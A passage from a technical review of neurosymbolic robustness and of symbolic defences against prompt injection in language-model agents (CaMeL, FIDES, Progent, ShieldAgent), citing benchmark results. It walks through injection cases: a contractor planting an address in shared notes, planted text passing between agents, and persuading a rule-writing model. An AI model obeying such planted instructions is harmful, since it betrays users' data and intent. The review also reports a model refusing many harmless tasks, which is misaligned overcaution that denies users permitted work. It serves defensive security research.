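OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, with some safeguards on. That figure isn't directly comparable to Opus 5's 2.0%, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on the larger set.

OpenAI also tested Astra with attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against Astra for instructions hidden in outside material. OpenAI links the improvement to adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to resist. It reports no separate results by length of reasoning. Because OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach for both training and testing, Astra could be less resistant to a different kind of attacker, just as KataGo learned to beat each adversary it trained against but lost to new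 ones.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it includes. Gray Swan's newer Frontier Hazard Tracker compares models from outside the companies that develop them. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a 2.3% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed, and Anthropic's models were only slightly worse. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from Nvidia, did worst, at 94.3%. Gray Swan says it funds these public assessments itself, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

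### How much room is left for a hybrid?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlights an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. Those tests included safeguards outside the model that check incoming material and block dangerous actions. Without the safeguards, about 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking on. Even with them, the result is compatible with attackers succeeding in about 2% of similar scenarios.

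A symbolic check that stopped all 48 attacks would only match Anthropic's existing safeguards on this test. To show that a hybrid does better, developers would need to use harder attacks and compare the same model with and without the symbolic part, against attackers who can study and adapt to each version.

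## Do logical rules make a classifier harder to fool?

Logical rules can make a classifier harder to fool, mainly when they force an attacker to deceive several detectors at once or perform a calculation the network would otherwise have to learn. In other tests, a network combined with a logic program was easier to attack than a network alone. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where researchers have run the same attack on similar networks with and without the symbolic part. Tests of language models lack this comparison.

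Researchers add rules either as a logic layer that reconciles the outputs of several detectors while the system is running, or as a logic-based loss that penalises the network during training for breaking the rules.

### A logic layer over several detectors

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, built a logic layer for road signs. A main network identifies the sign, and weaker auxiliary models detect its colour, shape and content. The layer's rules include necessary conditions for an answer, such as "a stop sign is an octagon", and sufficient ones, such as "a sign that reads STOP is a stop sign".

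Let o be the final answer (1 for a stop sign, 0 for anything else) and m the main network's answer. Let s stand for the detectors of sufficient features and t for the detectors of necessary ones. The layer calculates

probability of o ∝ exp( b(o) + w × [o = m] + Σ uᵢ × [sᵢ → o] + Σ vⱼ × [o → tⱼ] )

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The term b(o) adjusts for how common each answer is, and the system learns the weights w, u and v from examples.

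Suppose an attacker alters a speed-limit sign so that the main network outputs "stop sign", but the shape detector finds no octagon. The main network has a weight of 1, the octagon rule has a weight of 2, and b(o) is zero. The answer "stop sign" agrees with the network but breaks the rule, so it scores 1. The answer "not a stop sign" satisfies the rule and scores 2. The probability of a stop sign is then e¹ / (e¹ + e²), or about 27%, so the attack fails. If the attacker also fools the shape detector, the probability rises to 73%.

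The rules in this layer are weighted votes. If the main network had a weight of 3, the layer would output "stop sign" with 73% probability even though the shape detector found no octagon. KataGo's passing rule was stricter because it set the probability of a forbidden pass to zero.

### When both detectors fail together

Suppose an attacker can fool the stop-sign detector in 10% of cases and the shape detector in 10% of cases, and the system accepts a stop sign only if both detect one. The attacker's chance of success is

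P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If the two detectors fail independently, the chance that both fail is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If the shape detector fails in exactly the cases where the stop-sign detector fails, the chance is 10% × 100%, or 10%, and the second detector adds no protection.

An attack designed only for the first detector may rarely affect the second, so a test with such attacks can make the detectors' failures look independent. An adaptive adversary would instead look for the permitted alteration that maximises the combined error of both detectors. Even if most alterations fool only one detector, this attacker needs just one that fools both. Two networks trained on similar images may share many weaknesses. Gürel and colleagues suggest building the octagon detector with traditional computer vision instead, which could make shared failures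 less common.

Requiring agreement also makes the opposite attack easier, because someone who wants to hide a real stop sign has to fool only one of the two detectors. If each detector is fooled 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the attack works in 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of cases, compared with 10% for a single detector. Rules about sufficient features help here, because a detector that reads the word STOP can override a main network that misses the sign.

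### The road-sign experiments

Gürel and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the full pipeline is more accurate than its main network, averaged over clean and attacked images. In a simplified case, the main network is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones. With n detectors of sufficient features and n of necessary ones,

accuracy ≥ 1 − exp( −2n(α − ε)² )

Here α is how often a detector gives evidence for the right answer when it should, and ε is how often it gives evidence for the wrong one. If α is 0.8 and ε is 0.3, the guaranteed accuracy is about 92% with five detectors of each kind and about 99% with ten.

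The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent, given the correct answer and whether the image has been attacked. It also treats α and ε as fixed, but an attacker who learned about the new detectors could design images that change both.

The experiments used 12 types of German road sign, with American stop signs in some tests. The table shows accuracy for a standard network under several attacks. Pixel changes use the usual 0 to 255 scale.

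| Attack | Main network alone | With the logic layer |
|---|---|---|
| Physical alterations to stop signs | 5% | 87.5% |
| Changes of up to 8 per pixel | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| Changes of up to 32 per pixel | 3.6% | 26.1% |
| Adversarial fog, stronger setting | 34.2% | 62.8% |

The layer lowered accuracy on the full set of clean images only slightly, from 99.4% to 98.3%. It also helped networks that had already been through adversarial training. The scores for physical alterations are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of only 40 images.

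In all these tests, the attacker had full access to the main network but did not target the auxiliary detectors. The results show that attacks on one network often leave the others working, but not how well the system would resist someone trying to fool them all. The team also attacked copies trained to imitate either the main network or the whole pipeline, and reports that the pipeline still outperformed the baselines. Attacking a copy of the whole pipeline is closer to an adaptive attack, though its strength depends on how closely the copy matches the original.

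### A certified version

Testing can only show that particular attacks fail. In *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead calculated a certificate, which guarantees that no alteration to a given input within a stated limit can change the answer.

The image test used one detector for each of 18 kinds of primate and each of seven broader groups, such as apes and monkeys. Some rules place one class inside another (every gorilla is a great ape), and others exclude combinations (nothing is both a monkey and a lemur).

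The certificate has two parts. The first limits how far an attacker can move each detector's output. The researchers average the output over many copies of the image with random noise of size σ. If this average is p, and the attacker's total change to the image has length at most C, the new average must lie between

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ ) and Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. If p is 0.9 and C equals σ, the attacker can lower the output to no less than about 0.61. If C is twice σ, the limit is about 0.24, so a single detector could give the wrong answer.

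The second part calculates a bound on the logic layer's final probability that holds for every combination of outputs within those ranges. If the lower bound for the correct answer is above one half, the answer is certified. The calculation includes the case where all the attacked detectors fail together in the most harmful way, so it doesn't assume that they fail independently.

But the image test limits the attack to a randomly chosen share of the detectors. The table gives the share of cases certified correct at σ = 0.5.

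| Detectors attacked | C = 0.5, with rules | C = 0.5, without | C = 1, with rules | C = 1, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.9% | 47.6% | 73.1% | 16.8% |
| 30% | 69.1% | 47.4% | 43.5% | 16.1% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 46.4% | 26.2% | 15.8% |

The advantage at C = 0.5 shrinks from 35 percentage points to 9 as the attacker reaches more detectors. If all the detectors receive the same photograph, altering it affects all of them, so the 10% row describes an unusually restricted attacker. That restriction is more realistic for a system with separate cameras or sensors.

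The figures are also inconsistent with each other. In the first row, the pipeline with rules gives a guaranteed but wrong answer in 11.6% of cases at C = 0.5. No permitted change can correct these answers, so they must also be wrong on the unaltered images, yet the reported error rate on unaltered images is under 6%.

The certificate also requires calculating the logic layer's probabilities exactly, which can be infeasible for large sets of rules. *CARE* (2022) approximates this calculation with a neural network and reports higher certified robustness than earlier defences on large image datasets and on a test of detecting malware in PDF files.

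Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers satisfy their rules and can get through. If an attacker completely fools the gorilla detector, the pipeline may not be able to tell a gorilla from a chimpanzee or an orangutan, because all three are great apes and satisfy the same rules about groups.

### Rules as a training penalty

The other method needs only one main network. Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi (2026), in *NeuroShield*, trained a network to predict both a road sign's class and attributes such as its shape, colour and icon. Their total loss is

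classification error + λ₁ × logic loss + λ₂ × semantic loss

The logic loss compares the network's confidence in a class with its confidence in that class's attributes:

logic loss = −log T, where T is the smaller of 1 and ( Π pⱼ^wⱼ ) / p(class)

Here pⱼ is the probability of attribute j and wⱼ is its weight. Suppose the network gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9, "octagon" 0.3 and "red" 0.8, with both weights equal to 1. The product of the two attribute probabilities is 0.24, so T is about 0.27 and the loss is about 1.3. If the network raises "octagon" to 0.95 and "red" to 0.98, the product exceeds 0.9 and the penalty disappears. The network could also remove the penalty by lowering the probability of "stop sign" to 0.24, so the total loss also includes the ordinary classification error.

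The semantic loss rewards the network for spreading its confidence over classes with the same attributes, such as signs for different speed limits. This makes some mistakes easier to interpret, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who wants a car to read one speed limit as another.

The researchers tested two attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. FGSM takes one step in the direction the gradient indicates, and PGD takes several smaller steps, which usually makes it stronger. They also used each attack for adversarial training.

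| Training | No attack | FGSM attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.67% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| Rules only | 97.9% | 38.3% | 19.9% |
| FGSM training | 96.5% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| FGSM training with rules | 98.2% | 63.1% | 42.68% |
| PGD training | 4.5% | 43.6% | 38.65% |
| PGD training with rules | 98.5% | 65.75% | 56.0% |

Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues highlight gains over adversarial training of 18.1 percentage points against FGSM (from 45.0% to 63.1%) and 17.35 points against PGD (from 38.65% to 56.0%). Rules without adversarial training made the network worse against PGD, and the researchers conclude that symbolic logic alone is not enough.

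The 17.35-point gain is doubtful because its baseline, the PGD-trained network, classified only 4.5% of unaltered images correctly but 38.65% of attacked ones. True adversarial accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so either the training failed or the measurement went wrong. A better comparison is between the two FGSM-trained networks, where adding the rules raised accuracy against PGD by 7.7 points, from 35.0% to 42.68%.

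The study reports no adaptive attack. Although its introduction describes the rules as a filter on the network's answers, the equations use them only in training. An attacker can therefore target the class prediction directly, as FGSM and PGD do, without making the attributes look consistent with the rules. But both attacks depend on the gradient, which the extra losses might have masked, so a thorough test would also include gradient-free attacks.

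A consistency check at run time might not help much either. The class and attribute predictions all come from the same 512 numbers inside the network, so an alteration that changes those numbers could make all the predictions wrong together.

### The same network with and without a logic program

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) compared hybrids with purely neural systems across six tasks in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. They used Scallop, a programming language that lets a logic program take a network's probabilities as input. The program tracks the most probable ways of deriving each answer, and the error can pass back through it to the network during training.

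For each task, the hybrid and its neural counterpart used the same basic network. The attacker had full access to the system, including the logic program, which is a stricter test than attacking only the main network. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack. The accuracy after the attack is calculated from the reported share of accuracy lost. Ranges cover versions of the hybrid that tracked different numbers of derivations. The attacker's limits differed between tasks, so results are comparable only within a row.

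| Task | Neural system | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three handwritten digits | 98% → 80% | 98% → 91% |
| Adding five handwritten digits | 28% → 0.3% | 96–97% → 86% |
| Counting the 3s and 4s among five digits | 98% → 67% | 98–99% → 89–92% |
| Recognising objects (CIFAR-10) | 77% → 2% | 71–72% → 2–4% |
| Identifying leaves | 86% → 35% | 81–85% → 18–26% |
| Following paths (Pathfinder) | 73% → 21% | 73% → 1–2% |
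| Recognising spoken words | 86% → 29% | 85–88% → 11–16% |

The hybrid was clearly more robust on both kinds of digit task. Its network only had to read the digits, because the program did the adding or counting exactly. The neural system had to learn those operations too, which gave the attacker more to exploit. The counting task gives the fairest comparison because the two systems were equally accurate before the attack, whereas the neural system was already failing when it had to add five digits.

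On CIFAR-10, neither system was robust. Richards and colleagues write that the neural system kept higher accuracy under attack, but their figures imply about 2% for it and 2% to 4% for the hybrids. The hybrid's network detected 11 concepts, such as "has wheels", and a table of rules matched them to ten classes. A deer differs from a horse in the table only in having antlers, and a cat differs from a dog only in having retractable claws. An attacker can therefore turn one valid description into another by changing a single concept. The primate rules offered more protection because they required the outputs of several detectors to be consistent.

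The hybrids were less robust on leaves, paths and speech. The network detected shape, margin and texture in leaves, and the separate sounds of each word in speech. The rules described real structure in both kinds of data, but an attacker could still corrupt the network outputs they relied on.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Pathfinder shows another way a hybrid can fail. The network had to identify dots and sections of path in an image, and the program then used these to decide whether the dots were connected. In training, the network received feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

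Richards and colleagues plotted the detected facts and found that they did not match the images. The network output the same small circuit in the same place for every image, and a single dot, switched on or off, determined the program's answer. The program applied its rules correctly, but to invented facts, so an attacker who could flip that dot could flip the answer. The attack removed 97% to 99% of the hybrid's accuracy, compared with 71% of the neural system's.

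Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a network satisfies the rules and gets the right answers using the wrong concepts, like the driving system that represents pedestrians as red lights. In a simpler example, an alarm should sound when exactly one of two lamps is on. Suppose a network learns to label every lamp that is on as "off" and every lamp that is off as "on". It still gets every answer right. If one lamp is on, the network labels exactly one as "on", so the alarm sounds. If both are on or both are off, it gives them the same label, so the alarm stays silent.

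Accuracy tests can't detect the shortcut in this example, because it produces no wrong answers. Labelling individual lamps during training would rule it out, but requires more work. For Pathfinder, Richards and colleagues suggest rewarding the network for representing different images differently, or restricting how it can use the symbols. Unlike an ordinary network, the hybrid let the researchers inspect its intermediate facts and see that they were wrong.

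### From road signs to language

A logic layer can also work on text. R²-Guard, a safety filter for language models, reasons over categories of unsafe content. A filter of this kind estimates how likely a message is to belong to each category and applies rules that connect the categories. The estimates replace the detectors for stop signs and octagons.

For example, suppose a filter gives a message a 40% probability of being unsafe in general and an 80% probability of being fraud, and the rule is that all fraud is unsafe. The layer multiplies the two probabilities for each of the four combinations of "fraud" and "unsafe", then reduces the weight of the combination that breaks the rule, which is fraud that isn't unsafe. If it divides that weight by e² (about 7.4) and rescales the four weights to add up to 100%, the probability that the message is unsafe rises from 40% to 68%. A filter that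 blocks anything above 50% would now block the message.

The layer can therefore catch a message that gets past the general detector but not the fraud detector. If an attacker finds wording that also lowers the fraud estimate to 10%, the combined probability falls to 42% and the message gets through. This is the stop-sign problem again, and it is probably worse if one language model produces all the estimates, because wording that distorts one estimate may distort the others.

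Yang and colleagues tested their certified layer on text, although for accuracy rather than safety. Their detectors extracted three facts from news articles: a stock's price, its percentage change, and whether it had risen or fallen. Rules required the three to agree. When an attack could lower every detector's confidence in its top answer by 0.5, 100% of cases were certified correct with the rules and 94.7% without them. At 0.9, the figures were 58.8% with the rules and 38.4% without.

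The attack in that experiment changed the detectors' confidence directly, so it did not test what a person could achieve by editing an article. It also left the facts in the articles unchanged. A false report with a matching price, percentage and direction would satisfy every rule.

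## Can symbolic checks around a language-model agent guarantee that an attack fails?

A check outside the model can guarantee that certain actions never happen, however badly an attacker has misled the model. It can't guarantee that every attack fails, because the attacker may get what they want through an action the rules allow. Safety filters such as R²-Guard estimate how dangerous a message is, and an attacker can look for wording that lowers the estimate. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, three systems for protecting language-model agents, instead restrict what an agent can do after it has read the message.

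### Rules in a prompt and rules in a program

Suppose a developer writes "never email anyone outside the company" in an agent's instructions. The model receives that sentence, the user's request and any documents it reads as one sequence of tokens. Its training makes it likely to follow the developer's sentence, but an attacker can plant a sentence in a document that leads it to do otherwise, so the instruction doesn't guarantee that the attack fails.

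Now suppose the developer puts the rule in a program between the model and the email system. The model can draft a message, but the program checks the address before sending it. Even if planted text causes the model to write to an outside address, the program won't send the message.

This works only if every message passes through the program. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, trace the idea to the "reference monitor" of 1970s computer security, which checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough for people to verify. If the agent can also run commands on a computer with an internet connection, it may find a way to send the message without the email check.

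Narisetty and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Developers dealt with SQL injection by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the data, which worked better than trying to recognise malicious text. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so a language model can't reliably tell them apart. Narisetty and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nasr and colleagues on 12 defences that train the model or filter its text. Most of these defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

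According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the defences that give firm guarantees all keep the agent from making decisions based on untrusted data.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two language models, only one of which reads untrusted material. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

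1. A planning model reads the user's request, but none of the documents or messages involved. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which sets out the tool calls to make.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the results of tool calls in variables. The planning model doesn't see their contents.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, the interpreter passes the text to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
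4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the call and its tags, then allows or refuses it.

Because the plan is fixed, a document cannot add an action to it, such as a payment. Planted text can still affect which branch runs if the planning model wrote a branch that depends on a document. It can also change the values the quarantined model returns, so CaMeL also needs the tags and policies.

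Tracking values in this way is called information-flow control. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the standard rules for combining tags:

possible writers of a result = everyone who could have written any of its inputs

permitted readers of a result = only the people who may read all of its inputs

For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If an outsider could have edited either file, the summary is untrusted.

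### A planted recipient

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Ben the action points from Tuesday's meeting notes, adding that Ben's address is in the notes. An outside contractor can edit the notes and has replaced Ben's address with their own. The planning model has not read the notes, and it writes this program:

notes = read_file("Tuesday")

address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Ben's email address?", notes)

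points = ask_quarantined_model("What are the action points?", notes)

send_email(to = address, body = points)

The company's policy is:

allow send_email only if the recipient's address is trusted and the recipient may read the body

The quarantined model returns the contractor's address. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from a file an outsider can edit, so it tags the address as untrusted. The policy then blocks the email, however convincing the contractor's text was, because it checks where the address came from, not whether the address seems genuine.

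The policy would also have refused Ben's real address if the contractor had not changed it, because it would have come from the same file. The assistant could ask the user to confirm the address, but a hurried user might approve the wrong one. Narisetty and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests tire users and give attackers a person to deceive.

Now suppose the assistant takes Ben's address from the user's own contacts, and Ben is allowed to read the notes. The address is trusted, so the policy allows the email. The contractor can still plant a sentence telling the quarantined model to leave out an action point or report that a deadline has moved. Ben then receives false notes from his colleague's account, even though every check worked as intended.

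Costa and colleagues describe a similar case in which a planted email makes the model produce an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the body to be trusted too, but then the assistant could never send a summary of a document that outsiders can edit.

### What CaMeL's protection costs

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel applications. The tests plant instructions in the material the agent reads, such as one to send money to the attacker. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The threat model excludes attacks that only change text, like the false notes sent to Ben.

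The loss can be much larger. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on, using Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed only 49 of the 97 tasks, even without an attack. CaMeL and the researchers' own system both refused 17 of these harmless tasks, and another 22 failed under both because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger planning model might avoid many of those 22 failures, but there may be no workable plan when the policy forbids something the task requires.

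CaMeL also has to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds that it needs another can open that one too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its planning model wrote the program to allow for it.

### When one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly use several agents, with one delegating tasks to the others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's creators, tested whether the protection still works in this arrangement. The researchers gave each of three agents its own copy of CaMeL. A coordinating agent had to get information about job applicants from a database agent, then have a messaging agent send a summary to a colleague. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outsider.

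The first two agents followed their plans correctly, but the coordinator put the summary, which included the planted instruction, into its written request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated that request as coming from its user, so it added the email to its plan. Each agent had kept untrusted data out of its own planning, but the data became trusted when it passed from one agent to another.

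The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains or depends on the result of a tool call. They then adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks against each model in each set-up. CaMeL's policies were off, so the experiment tested only whether planted text could change the plan. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and how many harmless tasks the agents completed when not under attack.

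| Model | Attacks, no CaMeL | Attacks, CaMeL | Tasks, no CaMeL | Tasks, CaMeL | Tasks, repaired CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

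No attack succeeded against the repaired version with any model. Given the number of tests, the true success rate of these attacks could still be as high as 0.4% for each model. All the attacks that had succeeded against ordinary CaMeL used the gap between agents.

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the repair's further reduction in task completion as generally modest. That description fits Fable 5, but GPT-5.5 lost another 7 points, GPT-4.1 lost 13 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than 15. Fable 5's figures are hard to interpret because it often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Excluding the tasks it refused, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either the original or the repaired version.

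GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the experiment found a drawback to using CaMeL with that model and no benefit. AgentDojo's attacks are now too weak to show how much protection CaMeL adds to such a model. Stronger attacks might still succeed, since Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model it tested.

### FIDES and its labels

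In Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed, the planning model chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, rather than fixing the whole plan in advance. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. The planning model can also open the variable, but its later decisions then count as untrusted, and the policy blocks important actions.

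FIDES can relax this rule for very small pieces of information. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model can answer only yes or no, and the policy can let the planning model act on that answer. One bit is too little to carry an instruction such as "forward the inbox to this address". But an attacker can still control whether the answer is yes or no, so the exception would be dangerous if the question were whether to approve a payment.

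Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The checks alone were therefore enough to stop every injection in this test, and hiding data in variables mainly helped the agent finish more tasks with the checks on. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

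| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with checks, but average task completion across the four applications fell from about 84% with the unprotected agent to 50% with FIDES. Some of that loss was intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary tool calls, and FIDES did better with OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

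The zero means that no attack violated the policy, and it also depends on how the researchers counted and labelled. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on. Costa and colleagues inspected the recorded successes by hand and discounted those in which the policy had blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack had changed only text.

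They also labelled a data field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gives a clear baseline, but it fits the labels to the attacks in the test. An adaptive attacker would look for a field labelled trusted that an outsider can change. In one banking task, for example, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It decided from the amounts, which counted as trusted, without reading the untrusted descriptions. Someone who can make an unusually large payment into the account might be able to trigger the password change without planting any text.

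### Progent and its changing permissions

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent around the defence. Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, can sit between an existing agent and its tools. It checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules and blocks anything the rules don't allow. For the email to Ben, a rule might be:

allow send_email only if to = Ben's address

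A language model writes these rules from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. The model may need to change them as the agent learns more. For instance, if Ben's address is in the notes, the first set of rules can't include it.

Since planted text could influence such a change, a symbolic solver compares the old rules P with the proposed rules P′. It looks for any tool call that P′ would allow and P would block. If there is none, then

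calls allowed by P′ ⊆ calls allowed by P

and Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. If the contractor's text persuades the model to add the contractor's address, the solver will always detect that the new rules allow more. But it would detect the same thing if the model added Ben's real address, and the person or program giving approval has to tell them apart.

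With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. They also connected Progent to the widely used agent systems LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and OpenHands, and the attack success rate fell to around 1% in a simulated environment.

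In the main tests, the researchers approved every change automatically, to imitate a careless user. This makes the low attack rates more impressive, but they resulted from how well the language model wrote the rules, not from the guarantee against unapproved permissions. With the first set of rules and no changes, 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. When a person reviewed the rules and every proposed expansion, none did. Only 6% of changes needed approval, so the work might be manageable, although someone reviewing rules for a security experiment is probably more alert than an ordinary user.

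Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Progent enforced its rules correctly in these cases, but the rules allowed the wrong tool. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that rules people write by hand can also be wrong or incomplete. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product.

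Progent also doesn't track where a value came from. If a rule allows emails to Ben with any body, Progent allows an email containing another client's confidential file as well as one containing the notes. CaMeL or FIDES could refuse to send the confidential file because Ben isn't permitted to read it.

### ShieldAgent's estimates

*ShieldAgent* (2025) describes a system that relies more on a model's judgement. The system turns the agent's proposed action into simple true-or-false statements, such as "this action shares private data". It then retrieves the relevant rules, generates code to check each one, and explains any violation. It makes the final decision using a probabilistic calculation over the results.

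If an attacker disguises an action so that "shares private data" is judged false, a correct check will still allow the action. ShieldAgent's final decision is also probabilistic, so its rules, like those of the road-sign layer, give a weaker guarantee than a policy that always refuses a forbidden call.

| System | Who writes the policy | What fixed code enforces | What a model still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
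| CaMeL | Developers | The plan, the tags and the policy | What the plan contains, and what untrusted text means |
| FIDES | Developers | The labels and the policy | The next step, and what untrusted text means |
| Progent | A language model, with optional fixed rules from people | The current rules, and the need for approval to loosen them | Which permissions the task needs |
| ShieldAgent | Rules stored in advance | Checks of individual rules | Whether the statements about an action are true |

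The developers report widely different losses in performance. CaMeL lost 7 percentage points with OpenAI's o3, FIDES lost about 34 with GPT-4o, and Progent's loss was close to zero with GPT-4o. The comparison is only rough, because the models and policies differed and CaMeL's figures come from tests under attack. Still, Progent's smaller loss fits its design. It limits which tools the agent may call, but it doesn't hide untrusted results from the planning model, as FIDES does, or fix the plan in advance, as CaMeL does.

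### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a requirement about the whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to add such requirements. It converts the planning model's program into a diagram of every step and branch, then uses a model checker, a program that searches the diagram for any path that breaks a rule. For an agent that handles security alerts, one rule might be:

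on every path, if the agent opens a ticket, it later resolves or escalates it

If a path through the program breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the planning model tries to repair the program. Both steps happen before the agent calls any tool, so a plan that fails the check does no damage.

The researchers wrote one safe plan for handling an alert and seven unsafe versions of it. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers had designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows what the extra logic can do but isn't a fair comparison of the two systems. One unsafe plan never isolated the infected computer. An attacker might want this omission, and a check on individual calls can't catch it because there is no call to refuse.

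CaMeLoT can't replace the checks that run during the task. Of 28 AgentDojo policies taken from CaMeL, it could reproduce 22. The other six depended on facts that weren't available in advance, such as who can read a shared file during the task. An optional component uses a language model to extract requirements from the user's request, so these requirements can be wrong if the model misreads the request.

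### What adaptive tests have found

Most of these results come from AgentDojo's fixed attacks, which are not tailored to the defence being tested. Narisetty and colleagues argue that the same kind of testing made earlier, text-based defences look strong. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the approach they tested, and their study has not been peer reviewed.

They attacked Progent with a message meant to persuade the rule-writing model to allow the harmful action, by presenting it as a necessary step the user had already authorised. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the rule writer, on a selection of office, Slack and banking tasks.

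| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey, so the low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Progent also hampered the agent far more here than in its developers' tests with GPT-4o. The agent completed many fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model.

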